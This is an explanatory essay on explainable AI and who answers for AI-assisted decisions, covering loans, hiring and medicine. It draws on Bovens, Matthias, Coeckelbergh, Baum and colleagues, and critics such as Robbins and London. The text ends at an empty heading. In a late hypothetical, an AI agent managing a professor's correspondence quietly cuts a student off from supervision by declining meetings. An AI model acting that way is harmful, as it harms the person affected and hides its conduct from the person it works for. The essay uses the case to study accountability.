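# Explainable AI and responsibility for decisions in companies and the professions

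## What do transparency, explanation and responsibility mean for AI decisions?

Explainable AI is research into ways of giving people usable reasons for the outputs of AI systems. It matters most when those outputs inform decisions about particular people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, because people expect somebody to answer for such decisions. Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks her bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a scoring system licensed from a software company. Her score falls below the cut-off, and a loan officer reads the system's recommendation, agrees with it and signs a letter of refusal. The bakery owner wants to know why she was refused and whom to ask.

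There are at least four candidates. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system (EU law calls it the provider). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or decisions. The loan officer is a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and takes the final decision. The fourth is the executive at the bank who chose the system and paid for it. None of them knows everything about how the decision was made. The developer never saw the bakery owner's application, the officer saw it but does not know how the system produced the score, and the executive probably saw a sales presentation and some test results. The bakery owner, who has seen only the letter, is the affected person, the usual term for the applicant, patient, employee or customer whom a decision is about.

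### What transparency covers

Transparency means that people outside the team that built an AI system can get information about the system, its maker or its use. A company may share one of these kinds of information and withhold the others.

Some of the information concerns the model in general: what data went into it, how often it errs, and which uses the developer tested it for. A regulator could use these facts to ask whether the bank should have used the system on small food businesses at all. The bakery owner could not learn from them why her own application failed, or even whether it should have. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any single misdiagnosis as one of the errors they expected, without explaining to the patient why it happened.

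Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a person, in terms that person can use, why a system gave a particular output. It therefore depends on the listener as well as the model. An explanation that satisfies the developer's engineers may be useless to a baker whose application was refused. She wants to know why she was refused, and if the decision was based on a debt she has already repaid, a statement of reasons lets her find the mistake and contest it.

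To judge whether anybody was careless, an outsider also needs to know about the company's conduct, including who approved the system, what warnings they had and what they did about earlier complaints. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not provide this information. Companies disclose some of it in transparency reports, which set out facts about their AI models, risk management or conduct. Much of the rest depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records which system, data, settings and people produced a decision. Cooper and colleagues observe that computer scientists have tended to treat transparency as a property of models, and add that even a fully interpretable model would not be enough to identify who should answer for the harm it does.

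A post hoc explanation is one that the model or a separate method produces after the output. It may not be faithful, meaning that it may not identify what actually produced the output. The bank's letter might cite a short trading history, which sounds reasonable, when the score fell because of the bakery's postcode.

### Responsible in what sense?

Suppose the bank refused the loan because an analyst confused two customers with the same name and attached the other customer's debts to the application. The analyst is causally responsible, since the loan would have gone through without the mix-up. Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blameworthiness, which means deserving blame for an act, requires both causation and fault. On this view, an analyst who followed a sound procedure may have caused the refusal without being at fault.

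A person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly demand that she give reasons for it. The loan officer who signed the letter is answerable for it, even if she is blameless. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission at each one. They argue that the person who sets such an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This standard is strict, but it requires her to explain herself, which is a lighter burden than punishment.

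Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can exist without blame, since the law may make a bank pay even if every employee behaved well. Liability can also displace other forms of responsibility, because once someone has paid, the others who contributed to the harm may no longer feel responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) attributes this worry to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

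Accountability is the term with the most meanings, and many writers use it for any of the above. The most useful narrow definition comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), who studies public administration and had the institutions of the European Union in mind. For him accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body entitled to call the actor to account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The relation runs through three stages:

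1. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and, where something has gone wrong, explains and justifies it.
2. The forum questions the actor, and may challenge both the information and the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens uses the word "may" in the last stage because he requires only that consequences be possible. His idea of consequences is broad and includes bad publicity or the ordeal of explaining oneself on television. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody therefore still counts as a forum. The duty to explain can also be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit.

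Transparency alone fails this test. When a bank posts information on its website, readers gain no standing to ask questions and insist on a reply. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The bakery owner, by contrast, can rightly demand reasons, so the bank is answerable to her, but she has little power to penalise the bank for a bad answer unless a supervisor, an ombudsman or a court takes up her complaint.

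### Why the models are opaque

In an opaque model, or black box, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. One source of opacity is how machine learning works. In an older "expert system", programmers wrote down rules (if income is below this figure, refuse), and anyone with access could read a rule and correct it. Instead of following a list of written rules, a neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and turns the result into a new number for the next layer. Training makes small adjustments to the weights, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, points out that what the network has learned is then spread across all the weights, so people must infer it by feeding in test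 cases and observing the outputs. An engineer could therefore print every weight in the bakery owner's credit model and still not find the reason for her refusal.

The other source is secrecy. Developers withhold details to keep competitors from copying them and to tie customers to their own support services, according to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). Judges in several US states have relied on software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy showed that judges did not fully understand how the software calculated these probabilities, partly because the method was the vendor's property.

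Opacity caused by secrecy and opacity caused by complexity call for different remedies. A ten-line scorecard can be a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret. A court order would fix that by forcing the bank to disclose it, but disclosure would not make a large neural network understandable. A system bought from outside often has both problems, since the bank's staff could not follow the computation even if the contract allowed them to inspect it.

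### Many hands

Even if all the secrets came out, it might still be hard to say whose decision the refusal was. Theorists of organisations call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to establish who did what, and each contribution may look too minor to carry the blame. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people adopt rules they did not make and leave before their own rules take effect.

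Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The researchers who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others.

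Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. Some define the task and pick the data, others choose a type of model and train many versions of it, and another group monitors the version that goes into use. Cooper and colleagues describe how a bias can enter with the choice of data and grow at later steps. They also note that many teams start from a model that another company has already trained, which many people also helped to build. Systems made of several AI agents complicate matters further. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) counts the standing instructions, the user's request, the generated text and the effects of tools and other agents as separate contributions to a single result.

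Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, and Bovens describes four ways in which forums already cope with the problem. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without having to search for the individuals responsible. It can start with the person at the top and let her deal with her subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for all, which most people consider unjust except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which is fairest but needs the most information. The first is the practical choice for the bakery owner, who can address the bank and leave it to find the analyst.

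The worry that computers let people escape responsibility is much older than today's AI. A page attributed to an IBM training course of 1979 states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a post of February 2017. The post's author later reported that a flood had destroyed the original, and IBM's archivist could find no copy. IBM's website still quotes the line as the company's, at the head of Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025). In 1996 Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in a computerised society: the involvement of many people in one system ("many hands"); the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards; the use of the computer as a scapegoat; and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of a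 product while disclaiming responsibility for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers a quarter of a century later. The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because a model that learns from statistics will always make some errors.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide people who are in fact responsible. Matthias made the more radical claim that sometimes an AI system causes harm and no person can properly be held responsible for it. This situation is called a responsibility gap.

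Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. The operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. If it does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The operator did nothing unusual. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings in use, and that nobody could have predicted this particular failure. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they know enough about to control, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer is responsible. He concludes that society must either give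 up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

The example fits a credit model less well if the model no longer changes once it is sold, because the bank can then measure in advance how often it makes mistakes. Matthias foresaw this objection and answered that a good average does not rule out a mistake in a particular case. His answer is not fully convincing, because a bank that uses a system knowing it will wrongly refuse some share of creditworthy applicants has chosen to accept those refusals.

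Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They also argue that learning machines are only one of several causes, since bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before these machines did.

The gap he described is the culpability gap, where culpability means blameworthiness. Imagine that a credit bureau changes how it codes late payments. The developer tested its system before the change, the bank installs every update on time, and the loan officers follow their instructions. The bank refuses hundreds of creditworthy applicants, and everyone involved has an honest excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that where such excuses are common, people will take less care and victims will get compensation less often.

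The moral accountability gap is a loss of answerability, in which people can no longer explain to one another what they are doing and why. Suppose a personnel manager tells a colleague that she will not be interviewed for a promotion. When the colleague asks why, the manager can say only that the software ranked her eleventh. This gap can exist even when no one is at fault or threatening to sue. Opaque models are one cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people lack incentives and occasions to explain themselves, and a more readable model would not provide these.

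In the public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. Caseworkers in a benefits office used to decide claims with some discretion. When software takes over, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into code and the analysts who manage the data. These people often work for a private contractor and never meet the citizens affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors to US states who could not or would not say why their welfare systems had failed.

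The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. It arises when the people who build or use a system do not see that duty as theirs, or when they do but lack the skill or will to act on it. A product manager at the software company may believe that faster loan decisions benefit the public and that unfair refusals are the bank's concern. A loan officer may know that she should check each recommendation but have only three minutes per file.

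## Why might responsibility require an explanation?

The bank could give its loan officer more than three minutes per file, but the extra time would not tell her why the bakery scored so badly. Many philosophers think that this ignorance limits what others can hold her responsible for. Stated with the qualifications that make it hardest to refute, their argument runs:

1. When an AI system contributes to a decision that could seriously wrong someone, there should be a person whom others can properly hold responsible for that decision.
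2. The people who built or bought the system often cannot fill this role, whereas a person who sees the system's recommendation and takes the final decision can.
3. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing when they take it.
4. Someone who follows or rejects the recommendation of an opaque model, with no explanation of it, is often not in that position.
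5. The decider also owes the affected person reasons, and she cannot give them if she does not know what lay behind the recommendation.
6. Therefore such decisions often need a human in the loop who has an explanation of the recommendation.

The demand for a responsible person is a moral claim based on incentives and on what victims deserve. The claim that developers and buyers often cannot be that person is based on facts about large organisations and the limits of testing. The idea that responsibility requires knowledge goes back to Aristotle. Whether someone who relies on an opaque model lacks the required knowledge depends on the case, so the argument needs a convincing example. The duty to give reasons is based on the idea that people are responsible to someone as well as for something. This duty supports the demand for explanations independently of the argument from knowledge, so critics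 have to answer both.

### Knowing one's instrument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sets two conditions for holding people responsible for what they do. The action must originate in them, which excuses anyone acting under compulsion, and they must know what they are doing. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that a machine cannot be responsible because it lacks freedom and awareness, and that responsibility therefore stays with the people who build and use it. Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI*, however, expect people to treat systems that explain themselves in dialogue as partners, which could bear some limited responsibility for their part in the exchange.

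Automation already makes the control condition harder to meet, for example when an anti-missile system has to react faster than any person could decide. Explanations matter mainly for the knowledge condition. Aristotle lists things a person may not know when acting, including whom he is acting on, for what purpose, and with what instrument. Coeckelbergh remarks that philosophers have often ignored the instrument. This matters little when the instrument is a hammer, but a judge who consults software that estimates the risk of reoffending may know the defendant and the purpose of the sentence, but not how the software reached its estimate. She does not know her instrument well enough, and Coeckelbergh concludes that in a sense she does not know what she is doing when she relies on it.

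The condition cannot require complete knowledge of every tool, because then a driver with only a vague understanding of engines would never be responsible for a crash. The judge's ignorance is worse than the driver's because it concerns the grounds of her decision. If the estimate depends on the defendant's neighbourhood, she is unknowingly lengthening a sentence because of where someone lives.

Ignorance of this kind is not always an excuse. Coeckelbergh argues that such reliance is at least morally problematic, and may be a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. He adds that blaming users will not solve the problem, because somebody has to put them in a position to know more.

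### What deciders owe the people affected

Coeckelbergh's other justification is that people who use AI to make decisions about others owe them reasons. Discussions of responsibility usually focus on who is responsible for an outcome, but he also considers to whom that person is responsible. The bakery owner may rightly ask why a decision was made, and if she is in no position to ask, someone else may ask on her behalf.

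On this view, explainability matters because it helps people answer for their decisions. The loan officer has to explain the decision to the bakery owner, and the scoring system has to be transparent enough for her to do it well. This makes explanation easier in one respect, because nobody expects a person to give a complete causal history of a decision. People who explain themselves select what the listener wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh sees no reason to ask more of people who use AI. But it also requires the bank to have staff who are willing to explain and trained to imagine what an applicant might ask. He recommends asking the people affected what explanations they want.

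The two justifications differ on when an explanation is needed. If the bank obtains one only after the bakery owner complains, it can still tell her what produced the score, which may be enough for her to contest it. But the loan officer did not have that information when she signed the letter, so it cannot have been her reason for signing. The knowledge condition requires an explanation before the decision. In some settings, no explanation could come soon enough. Coeckelbergh gives the example of high-frequency trading, where anyone who asks "Why?" always asks too late, and suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

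### Why someone should be to blame

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument from knowledge, using a single case throughout. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management position, and April, a Black woman, has applied. If Herbert turns her down because of her race and gender, he deserves blame and may face legal action. But suppose the company leaves the whole selection to an automated system, which ranks April last and drops her from the process. Her race and gender decisively influenced the ranking. April has suffered much the same wrong, yet no person decided to exclude her.

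Baum and colleagues are concerned with blameworthiness, which they call accountability, so they want to close the culpability gap. One of their two reasons is that a manager who can fairly be blamed or sanctioned has a motive to take care, and careful managers should make better and fairer hiring decisions. If only the developer had this motive, they argue, many companies would use the system carelessly, since those companies would have little to worry about as long as the system stayed on the market.

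The other reason is justice. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, the two women are in the same moral position, since each has suffered harm and neither can blame anyone. This seems wrong, because many people helped set up and run the system that harmed April. She should be able to direct her anger at someone who admits the wrong, apologises and makes amends.

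This second reason depends heavily on intuition. A sceptic might say that April needs a fair hearing for her application more than she needs a culprit, and that it would be enough if someone had to answer for the decision. Baum and colleagues concede that answerability would help, but maintain that a victim of discrimination should also be able to call for sanctions and have someone who is a fitting target of resentment.

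### Why the developer is often the wrong person

Companies could try to trace the blame to something done before the decision. People are indirectly responsible for an outcome when it results from an earlier fault of theirs, such as neglecting to stay informed. A developer who skipped the tests for racial bias would be indirectly responsible for April's rejection.

One difficulty is the problem of many hands, where so many parties are involved that it is unclear who is responsible. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, those parties include the car's manufacturer, the supplier of its laser sensors and the company that put it on the road. Baum and colleagues add that this confusion suits the companies, because they can easily excuse themselves from responsibility.

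Even when an investigator can find the right people, those people may not have been able to foresee the harm. A well-tested system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way. Testing for bias is also difficult because it requires data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, which developers often do not have. Overall statistics can also hide a bias against some group.

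Finally, the developers may have built the best possible system. Baum and colleagues imagine a hiring system that is less biased than any alternative, including a human manager, but still puts Black queer women from poor backgrounds at a disadvantage in rare cases. They think neither the developer nor the company using the system has done anything wrong.

Even if the company has chosen to accept a small error rate, as with the bank's credit model, that is a different act from discriminating against April, and she wants someone to be responsible for the discrimination. Baum and colleagues do not fully excuse the companies, since developers or buyers that could and should have done more bear indirect responsibility alongside the person who took the decision.

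So Baum and colleagues propose making Herbert a human in the loop, which would make him easy to identify and give him the chance to stop a bad outcome. He would also be well placed to notice if the system kept marking down the same kind of applicant, and so to discover that its developers were at fault. But to be blameworthy, Herbert must also meet the knowledge condition.

### What Herbert can know

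Philosophers often describe a single action in several ways. Suppose a woman flips a switch, turns on the light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for her action under the description "turning on the light", but not under the description "electrocuting her neighbour", because she was in no position to know that she was doing that. Under the knowledge condition as Baum and colleagues formulate it, people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions.

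Suppose the system recommends excluding April because of a bias against Black women, and Herbert follows the recommendation without an explanation. He knows that he is rejecting April and is responsible for that, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. He is not indirectly responsible either, because the system has been through an accreditation process and he has good reason to believe it is free of such bias.

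A list of the factors that weighed most in the recommendation would help Herbert spot discrimination. If the list includes race and gender, he can see immediately that following the recommendation would be discriminatory. It is more likely to contain proxies, which are innocent-looking facts that correlate with race, such as April's university, hobbies and postcode. These should make him suspicious. He may recognise that the university is historically Black and that the postcode covers a mostly Black neighbourhood, or wonder why hobbies should matter for a management job. He can then check how the system rated candidates with otherwise similar profiles.

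The list puts Herbert in a position to know that following the recommendation may well be discriminatory, though it does not prove that it is. If he goes ahead without checking, he can no longer plead ignorance. But the list only helps him if he already knows that such models can pick up biases. Baum and colleagues accept that he may not be responsible for the discrimination if nobody has taught him this, and suggest that the blame may fall on whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

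An explanation therefore makes it possible to blame Herbert. April benefits either way, because he may now notice the bias and keep considering her, and if he does not, she can hold him responsible.

### When Herbert disagrees with the system

Baum and colleagues then make the case harder. Towards the end of a long selection procedure, Herbert has read the ten leading applications himself and placed April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and he would reconsider if someone gave him grounds to. The system, however, recommends three other applicants.

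The system may have a fault or a bias, or it may have detected something that Herbert missed, for example that applicants with this combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which. He may wrong April by following the system or harm his employer by overruling it, so his choice is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues point out that his choice would be arbitrary even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, because he could not tell which option would do it. They conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

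Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes helps him to back whichever of the two has the better record. But the records may be equally good, and in hiring a record is hard to establish because the company rarely finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

The argument leads to a dilemma for any company that combines an opaque system with a human decision-maker. When the two agree, or when the human has conclusive reasons anyway, the recommendation makes no difference. When they disagree and the human is unsure, the recommendation could improve the decision, but it also deprives the human of the knowledge needed to be responsible for it. The first claim is a little overstated, since a second opinion that agrees can still give some reassurance. The second is stronger, because a company buys such a system largely for the cases in which its managers would otherwise have chosen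 differently.

A list of factors may not be enough to settle the disagreement. If the list is "Yale degree, foreign language, work abroad", Herbert will be baffled, because those are his own reasons for wanting April. He also needs to know that the combination counted against her because people with that background tend to leave soon. He can then weigh whether the company needs someone who will stay for ten years or whether two good years from April would be worth having.

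Baum and colleagues call this a reason explanation. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the facts that actually count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acted, whether or not they were true. Someone who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, even though the belief is false. Because systems make mistakes, Herbert needs the machine's counterpart of motivating reasons, which is the information, right or wrong, that led to the recommendation. The explanation should be faithful and should state which items counted for April and which against her, how much each counted, and whether any of them changed how much another counted. It need not mention everything, since people explaining their own actions also give only the most relevant reasons.

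With this information Herbert can work out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. They may disagree about a fact. If the explanation cites April's lack of experience, he can check her CV to see which of them is wrong. Or they may use the same facts but give them different roles, which Baum and colleagues call a disagreement of relation. Their example is a bribe that April's mother paid to get her into Yale. The system cancels the credit for the Yale degree and also counts the bribe against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert agrees that the degree no longer counts for much, but he has low moral character and regards a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the company.

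Suppose Herbert receives only a counterfactual explanation, which states that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the university. He can't tell from this whether the bribe cancelled the credit for the degree, counted against April directly, or did both. He agrees with one of these roles but not the other, so he still doesn't know what he should do. A reason explanation would show which role or roles the bribe played. He may then dismiss the recommendation for his own disreputable reasons or come round to it, but he will be responsible for the decision in either case because the explanation ensures that he knows what he is choosing.

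It also lets him cite his reasons afterwards, as Baum and colleagues mention in passing, and so answer to April in the way Coeckelbergh requires. Researchers disagree about whether any existing method can provide such an explanation. Graff (2025) denies it in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, while Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its reasons.

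### Where the argument stops

Baum and colleagues claim only that an informed human in the loop is one good way to ensure that someone is responsible for a decision, and in some settings the best or only way. They make an exception for decisions under extreme time pressure. If self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies leave no time to hand over control, let alone explain the situation, it may be right to let the car act and accept the responsibility gap. They reject this exception for autonomous weapons because they consider the stakes too high.

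Another exception covers decisions that matter little. A streaming service's film recommendations could be discriminatory too, but it would hardly be worth making a person responsible for each one. Baum and colleagues also accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable if the people affected are compensated for having nobody to hold responsible.

The argument concerns moral responsibility and does not settle who is legally liable. For example, the law can still make a car's registered keeper pay for any damage the car does. A company therefore cannot conclude from this argument that it escapes liability whenever its system is opaque.

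### From an argument to a principle

Explanation had entered the general principles of AI ethics well before this argument appeared in full. Floridi and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six sets of AI principles, containing 47 in total, and found that most fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") with accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"). The idea was already popular under other names. According to *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, the novelty was presenting it as a principle.

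Floridi and colleagues hold that the other four principles depend on the fifth. For instance, people must understand what good or harm a system does, and they can decide sensibly what to delegate only if they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires holding people and organisations to account when something goes wrong, which requires "some understanding of why this outcome arose". Floridi and colleagues also recommend a framework that would let individuals obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, with professional associations helping to adapt it to each industry.

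*AI4People* asserts that accountability requires some understanding but does not show in detail why. Baum and colleagues argue for a stricter requirement, though only for one kind of responsibility. *AI4People* calls for an explanation to be available especially after a bad outcome, whereas Herbert, the decision-maker in Baum and colleagues' example, needs one before he decides.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. That consideration might be greater accuracy in medical diagnosis, the need for speed in an emergency, or the risk that a full explanation would reveal sensitive details about a job applicant. Like Coeckelbergh, he thinks that both the people who make a decision and the people affected by it have a claim to an explanation. The first group needs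 it to keep control of their own judgement, and the second to find out whether their trust in the process is warranted.

Cheon is replying here to the philosopher Scott Robbins, who holds that explanations are only for decision-makers. Robbins argues that a loan applicant who is told that her debts were too high for her income cannot tell whether this was a fair reason to refuse her. Cheon answers that the applicant may need an explanation to judge the decision, even if she also needs other knowledge. This seems right for the bakery owner, who could spot the repaid debt without knowing much about lending.

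Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, makes a broader case for requiring explanations but draws a less strict conclusion. He argues that even people who care only about good outcomes should want explanations, because they help decision-makers judge when to rely on a system and help others correct its mistakes. An applicant who accepts every fact in her file may still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. He also endorses arguments that do not depend on outcomes, such as the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's claim that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests.

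Buijsman, however, thinks the decision must be explainable, but the model may remain opaque if it has a suitable role. He advises against systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. Herbert could instead use an opaque system to find passages in April's application that he had overlooked, read them himself and decide on their merits. He could then give April a full account of his reasons without mentioning the system. Buijsman's requirement preserves most of what Baum and colleagues want, but it would rule out the ranked shortlist that Herbert's company bought.

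Kevin Baum has since written with colleagues about AI agents, which take so many small steps that nobody could review each one. They propose that the person in charge set out in advance the reasons and limits that should guide the agent, then inspect what it has done and revise her instructions. They imagine a professor whose agent handles her correspondence and, by declining one meeting after another, quietly cuts a student off from supervision. The professor may not be able to reconstruct what led to each refusal, but the student is still owed an answer. She is open to blame unless she can either justify the refusals or admit that her instructions were inadequate and explain why she could not have known.

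In the paper on agents, Baum and colleagues thus start with answerability and turn to blame only if the answer fails, whereas the argument about Herbert was about blame from the start. They still require explanation. The agent's records must let a person compare what it did with her instructions, and a million justifications that only a machine could read would not be enough. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until its developers can meet this requirement.

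## Can someone be responsible for an AI decision nobody can explain?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, but nobody concluded that the doctors did not know what they were doing or that patients had no one to complain to. Several critics of the argument for explanation think the use of opaque AI systems should be judged the same way, and others reject different steps of the argument.

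### Is a good track record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison with medicine in 2019. According to Buijsman, who disagrees with him, London notes that medicine often lacks a theory of why a treatment works, so doctors have to go by results. If they chose a less accurate system because they could understand it, they would miss some diseases and send other patients for needless tests. London concludes that accuracy should come first, because doctors have a duty to prevent such harm.

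When applied to responsibility, this reasoning undercuts the claim that someone who follows an opaque model often cannot know what she is doing. A radiologist may know that the system finds more tumours than she does, and perhaps that is all she needs to know.

But reliability has to mean more than a good test score. Buijsman describes Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's work, which also requires that experts have grounds to connect what a system measures with what it predicts. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still fail this requirement. Another critic Buijsman discusses, Maya Krishnan, argues that companies don't need explanations to find discrimination either, because they can compare outcomes across groups.

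A good track record is a poor answer when someone asks why a particular decision was made. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone replies that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it. The bank would be giving the bakery owner much the same reply if it told her that its system is usually right.

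The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because a doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works still knows she is prescribing it for the patient's pain, while a loan officer who follows an opaque score doesn't know the grounds for her own decision. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that her only reason for endorsing the score is that "the AI said so", which makes her an instrument of the system. This is a little unfair, since she could also cite the score's test results, but those are the same for every applicant and so can't explain why she refused a particular applicant.

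London's argument works best where people can check the outputs. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) gives the example of a system that classifies moles. If it calls a mole cancerous, the doctor can find out with a biopsy whether it is, and the system's reasons hardly matter. The biopsy catches only false alarms, though, since a mole that the system calls harmless will probably not get one. Nobody can run a similar check on whether a hiring system picked the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, the company may have turned away someone better.

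Buijsman's answer to London also looks at outcomes. An accurate system improves decisions only if people use it well. In one experiment he cites, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9% with the system and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another study, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because the better system made them less careful. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation methods have done little to solve this problem. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

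If London is right that it can be reasonable to follow an opaque but reliable system, then Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, has an excellent excuse for discriminating against April. The reliability argument can therefore justify using the system, but it also makes it harder to find someone to blame when the system wrongs somebody.

### Explain the decision or change the tool

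Robbins, who tells the story of the sponge, thinks the demand for explainable AI is misdirected. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and he thinks it would be absurd to require that all children be "explicable". In his view, decisions that can harm someone should be explained, no matter who or what makes them.

A requirement that covered all AI would therefore prohibit useful systems for no good reason. One of Robbins's examples is a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins argues that the system cannot cause harm, because without it the operator would have had to catch any missed case alone. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume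 that no alert means no cardiac arrest.

Baum and colleagues can accept all this, since they already limit their argument to decisions that could seriously wrong someone. They have more trouble with what Robbins calls a catch-22. Suppose a bank uses a system that explains why it refuses loans. The loan officer can overturn a refusal if the reasons are that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, and let it stand if they are heavy debts and a low income. But she can do this only because she already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that the bank could therefore have written those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

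Robbins agrees that a refused loan applicant is owed an explanation, but he rejects the conclusion that the loan officer should get one from an opaque model. He would rather the bank stopped using such models for decisions that require explaining.

Herbert's disagreement with the system over April shows a way out of the catch. He had not considered that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly, so he could not have written this into a program. But once he saw it in an explanation, he could judge whether it was fair to consider. People can also know which facts may count without knowing how much weight to give them. A bank may be certain that debts, income and years of trading are fair grounds for a lending decision, and still need data on thousands of past loans to learn which combinations lead to default.

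Robbins foresees part of this reply, suggesting that if a medical system turned out to rely on patients' eye colour, researchers could test whether eye colour really indicates the disease and, if it did, add it to a conventional program. That is sensible for a lasting medical fact, but Herbert has a position to fill and cannot wait for the research.

Robbins's practical advice is more convincing than the catch-22. If a readable model does the job as well as an opaque one, the bank has little excuse for using the opaque one, and Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman also suggests giving the opaque model a different role. In one of his examples, a health insurer uses an AI system to score claims. The insurer pays the high-scoring claims automatically, and an employee examines the others without help from AI. Customers whose claims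 are paid have nothing to contest, and those whose claims are refused can ask a person who knows the reasons.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

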